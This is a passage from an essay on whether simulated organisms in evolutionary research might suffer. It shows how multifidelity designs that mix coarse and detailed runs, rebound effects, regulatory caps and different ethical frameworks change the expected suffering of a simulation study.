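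Tomasik's critics reply that these characters don't monitor their own states in the way that makes an experience conscious. He accepts that monitoring is relevant but doubts that it is all that matters. He cites the psychologist Klaus Scherer's theory that emotion has five components, including evaluating events, preparing to act and monitoring oneself. Counting only the monitoring, he says, is like counting only the manager of a team. We may favour monitoring because it is the part of the mind we can observe by introspection.

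The philosopher John Searle objects that calling a lawn "thirsty" is only a figure of speech, and that if simple goal-directed behaviour counted as really wanting something, a falling stone would want to reach the centre of the Earth. Tomasik accepts this conclusion, which makes his view consistent but harder to apply. His essay *What Are Suffering Subroutines?* points out that two electrons that repel each other also seem to reveal a preference, and that particles vastly outnumber software processes. If everything counts a little, the biologist learns nothing from the view until she knows how much less a particle or a rule counts than a brain.

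That essay suggests listing the possible interpretations of a process, multiplying the value of each by its plausibility, and adding up the results. If frustrating a real agent's goals has a value of −100, and the plausibility of interpreting a forager as such an agent is one in a million, then starving it has a value of −0.0001. Nobody has a method for working out that plausibility. Tomasik himself is undecided about how much weight simple processes deserve, and says he feels little concern for present-day software.

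A stronger version of his view would make the ratio easier to estimate. Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, proposes that consciousness is intrinsic to all computation. If suffering grew roughly in proportion to the amount of computing, w would equal the ratio of the amounts of computing, and a plan that reduced computing time would reduce suffering by the same proportion. A simulated brain would count for more than a forager because it performs far more operations. But he also thinks different computations may have very different kinds of experience, so suffering may not scale this way.

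Others think that suffering requires specific structures. *Key questions about artificial sentience* describes how a consciousness researcher might one day advise engineers against building a system that behaves like an agent and has a global workspace, a shared channel that makes information available to many parts of the mind. The danger would come from reward and punishment signals sent to that workspace, where they shape learning and goals and lead to self-protective behaviour. Nobody can yet define each of these conditions in exact computational terms, which such advice would require.

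If something like this is right, neither an equation for gene frequencies nor a forager with a fixed rule can suffer. The biologist could keep w at zero by leaving out one of the required structures, but those structures may be what makes an animal's behaviour hard to predict. If she gives her foragers memory and lets them learn from hunger so that they track the detailed animals better, she may raise both the correlation and the suffering ratio.

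Saad doubts that existing computer technologies are clearly of the right kind to produce consciousness, and finds brain emulations more promising because they would function more like brains. On those grounds w should be small. But Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that even people who think consciousness is all or nothing should give simple learning programs some chance of mattering. The biologist would need to be very sure of a structural theory to set w to exactly zero.

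### When coarse runs stop saving suffering

With the best division of runs, the total suffering as a share of what detailed runs alone would involve is

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√w)²

The coarse runs stop helping when this equals 1. Taking the square root gives ρ√w = 1 − √(1 − ρ²), so the break-even ratio is

w = (1 − √(1 − ρ²))² / ρ²

| Correlation ρ | Break-even w |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
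| 0.9 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the design would still save a little suffering even if a coarse run involved half as much as a detailed one. But this assumes the biologist knew w when she chose how many coarse runs to do. If she planned for a w of 0.0001, she would do about 304 coarse runs for each detailed one. The next table shows what happens if she is wrong. Every plan matches the precision of 1,000 detailed runs, and the last four columns give the total suffering, measured in detailed runs.

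| Coarse runs per detailed run | Detailed runs | Coarse runs | w = 0.0001 | w = 0.001 | w = 0.01 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 | 100 | 30,600 | 104 | 131 | 406 | 3,160 |
| 30 | 128 | 3,830 | 128 | 131 | 166 | 510 |
| 10 | 188 | 1,880 | 188 | 190 | 207 | 376 |

With 304 coarse runs per detailed run, the saving disappears once w passes about 0.03, and at 0.1 the study involves three times as much suffering as 1,000 detailed runs. If the biologist's original guess was right, doing only 30 coarse runs per detailed run adds about as much suffering as 24 detailed runs, but it still saves some suffering until w reaches 0.23. Thirty is also close to the best choice if her ratio is 0.01 because of the unlikely high value in the earlier example. A biologist who is unsure about suffering in simple minds should therefore do far fewer coarse runs than her computers allow.

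The same arithmetic applies to models of intermediate detail, where sentience may be hardest to judge. Suppose she has a coarse model with a correlation of 0.9 and a w of 0.0001, and could add one with a simplified nervous system and a correlation of 0.99. The coarse model alone brings total suffering down to 19.8 percent of the original. Under Peherstorfer and colleagues' extension of the formula to three models, adding the intermediate model lowers this to 7.9 percent if one of its runs involves a tenth of the suffering of a detailed run, but saves nothing more if one involves over about 51 percent. The *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* explains that a model's contribution depends on all the others in the estimate, so she can't decide whether to add the new model from its properties alone.

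Engineers have achieved much larger savings than 90 percent. Peherstorfer and colleagues report cutting computing time by a factor of up to 10,000 in tests on a damaged plate and a chemical reactor. To cut suffering by a factor of 10,000, the biologist would need a coarse model with a correlation above 0.99995, even if its runs involved no suffering. A correlation that high seems very unlikely in simulations whose outcomes depend on who happens to find food.

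### The cost of a wrong answer

A study that reduces suffering but misleads people may cause more suffering later. Animal researchers have long argued about this. Katherine Button and colleagues, in their 2013 paper *Power Failure*, examined studies of sex differences in how rodents learn a water maze. The studies used 22 animals on average, but each would have needed 134 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the typical difference. Together they used 420, so one adequate study could have answered the question with about a third of the animals. The statistician Peter Bacchetti replied that small samples are not the real problem, because each extra animal adds less information than the last and no particular size separates worthless studies from useful ones.

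Suppose a drier climate really raises cooperation by 2 percentage points, and a biologist compares two climates with 10 detailed runs in each, corrected using coarse runs whose results have a correlation of 0.95 with the detailed ones. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the biologist has only a 17 percent chance of getting a statistically significant result. A significant difference would have to be at least 3.9 points, nearly double the true one.

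Eight such teams would use 160 detailed runs. If they pool their results, they have the same 81 percent chance of detecting the effect as one study with 160 runs, and no animals suffer needlessly. If they report separately, there is a 77 percent chance that at least one team announces a significant effect, and its estimate of that effect will usually be much too large. Readers may then ask for the study to be repeated. So Bacchetti is right if researchers combine their data, but Button and colleagues' worry is justified if they don't.

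Sharing should be easier for simulations than for rodents. *The Interests of Digital Minds* cautions that guidelines for animals may not suit digital minds, but predicts that the differences will bring new opportunities as well as problems. One opportunity is that researchers can record everything in a detailed run and use it again for another question. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* lists old data, samples and fitted models among the sources that multifidelity methods can reuse. If the biologist later wants to know how often animals punish cheats, she can look for punishment in the hundred populations she has already simulated, which a laboratory can rarely do with animals that have died.

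With sampled lives, an unnoticed bias is the greater danger. A million lives cause almost no suffering compared with a detailed run, but suppose there is a 5 percent chance that other researchers distrust the answer and repeat the study using 1,000 detailed runs. The expected total is then 5 × 10^39 organism-seconds, half that of the hundred-run plan. Nearly all of this comes from the possible repeat, so the biologist would do more good by making her answer credible than by sampling fewer lives.

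People might also act on a wrong answer. If a false result led a government to approve a programme of 1,000 detailed runs that it would otherwise have refused, the error would add 10^41 organism-seconds. Considering suffering alone, using a hundred detailed runs to correct the answer would be justified only if they lowered the chance of that mistake by more than 10 percentage points. Ten detailed runs would need to lower it by more than 1 point. If nobody will act on the answer, it is hard to justify any detailed runs this way.

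### Cheaper studies, and more of them

The savings described so far depend on the number of studies staying the same. If each study needs a tenth of the computing, researchers may do more of them. Economists call this a rebound, and it can cancel a saving or even reverse it.

Suppose both the computing and the suffering in a study fall to a fraction x of what they were, and the number of studies rises by a factor of x^(−e). The exponent e measures how strongly researchers respond to the lower cost. Total suffering then changes by a factor of x^(1 − e). With x at 0.104, as in the hundred-run plan,

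| e | Number of studies, relative to before | Total suffering, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 3.1 |

If researchers always use up a fixed computing budget, e is 1. With enough computing for 1,000 detailed runs, and coarse runs that each take a ten-thousandth as much, they could do nearly ten corrected studies instead of one uncorrected study. Those studies would include about 970 detailed runs in total, so researchers would get many more answers but spare hardly any animals. Tomasik similarly expects most simulated worlds to be short-lived because many short ones fit into the computing budget of one long one, though he isn't writing about research designs. Nobody can measure e for detailed simulations of evolution before they exist.

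At the scale of a biosphere, a rebound is unlikely to cancel the saving from sampling lives. Researchers would have to run about 4 × 10^28 studies of a million lives each to match the total in 1,000 detailed runs. At the biologist's own scale, ten thousand such studies would be enough.

A cap on total suffering would prevent the rebound. Suppose regulators allow the whole field as much suffering each year as 100 detailed runs would cause. A researcher who uses it all on detailed runs gets a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, while one who uses detailed runs to correct coarse ones gets about 0.45 from the same allowance. Researchers would want better coarse models because these would give them more precise answers under the cap. Regulators could lower the cap as the models improve.

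The cap has to cover coarse runs too. If regulators count only detailed lives, researchers have an incentive to do as many coarse runs as they can. In the plan with 30,600 coarse runs, if the true w were 0.01, the coarse runs would involve three times as much suffering as the detailed runs, and none of the suffering in the coarse runs would count toward the cap. Regulators could instead assign each type of model an official w and revise it as theories of sentience improve. They would also have to monitor anyone who can copy the software, which is far harder than inspecting a laboratory with cages. If they set the cap above what researchers would have used anyway, it would have no effect.

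### Three ways of counting

Someone who wants to minimise expected suffering can use all the formulas above. She adds up the suffering she expects in the coarse runs, the detailed runs and the sampled lives, and from a wrong answer, then picks the plan with the smallest total that still tells her what she needs to know. She will usually start with sampled lives, because they involve so little suffering, and then add whole runs until another would cause more suffering than it is likely to prevent. If the question affects nobody's welfare, she may decide not to study it.

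Someone who prioritizes extreme suffering has to decide what counts as extreme. Tomasik compares two ways of adding up suffering above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 on a 100-point scale that is relative to an animal's own normal life. A starving forager in a coarse run suffers at 90 and has a moral weight of 0.0001. A starving animal in a detailed run also suffers at 90 but has a weight of 0.5.

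If the threshold applies before the weights, both animals are in extreme suffering, and they count for 0.009 and 45. If it applies afterwards, the forager's 0.009 falls below 20 and counts for nothing, however many foragers there are. Tomasik prefers to apply the threshold first. Otherwise, he argues, the agony of a mind far richer than ours could make human torture look like a pinprick. People who think a simpler mind feels less pain, not just that its pain matters less, would apply the weights first and could run coarse simulations freely.

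Giving extreme suffering priority also changes which detailed runs are worth doing. In the earlier example about rare events, the biologist needed 100 detailed runs instead of 5,800 because she gave 80 of them long droughts. Suppose a drought run contains 50 times as much extreme suffering as an ordinary run. Her 100 runs then contain as much as 4,020 ordinary runs. The 5,800 random runs, 2 percent of which have droughts, would contain as much as about 11,500 ordinary runs. Her design therefore cuts the number of runs by 98 percent, but the extreme suffering by only 65 percent.

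To measure this, she could use conditional value-at-risk, which *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* defines as the average severity of the worst share of outcomes. Engineers use it to study failures, and she could apply it to the worst 1 percent of lives. She would have to multiply it by the number of lives in that group, since the average is the same for one run as for a thousand. Accurate estimates of such extremes typically take thousands of simulations or more, according to the review, so she should calculate the figure from lives she has already simulated rather than simulate more animals just to measure their suffering.

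Someone who limits how much each individual may suffer doesn't trade one animal's suffering against another's. Such limits can permit sampled lives, which the biologist can end early, but not whole detailed runs. Doing a hundred detailed runs instead of a thousand would violate the limits fewer times, but the plan would still be unacceptable. This person would choose the sampled lives even if they might give the wrong answer.

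Coarse runs raise a harder problem for this view. If a forager with a one in a million chance of being sentient has the same protection as an animal that is certainly sentient, then letting it starve slowly may also be forbidden, which would rule out the coarse runs too. If protection starts only above some probability, the biologist has to choose that threshold, and a small change in her theory of sentience could move a whole class of models from permitted to forbidden. Someone who minimises expected suffering would respond to the same change by doing somewhat fewer coarse runs.
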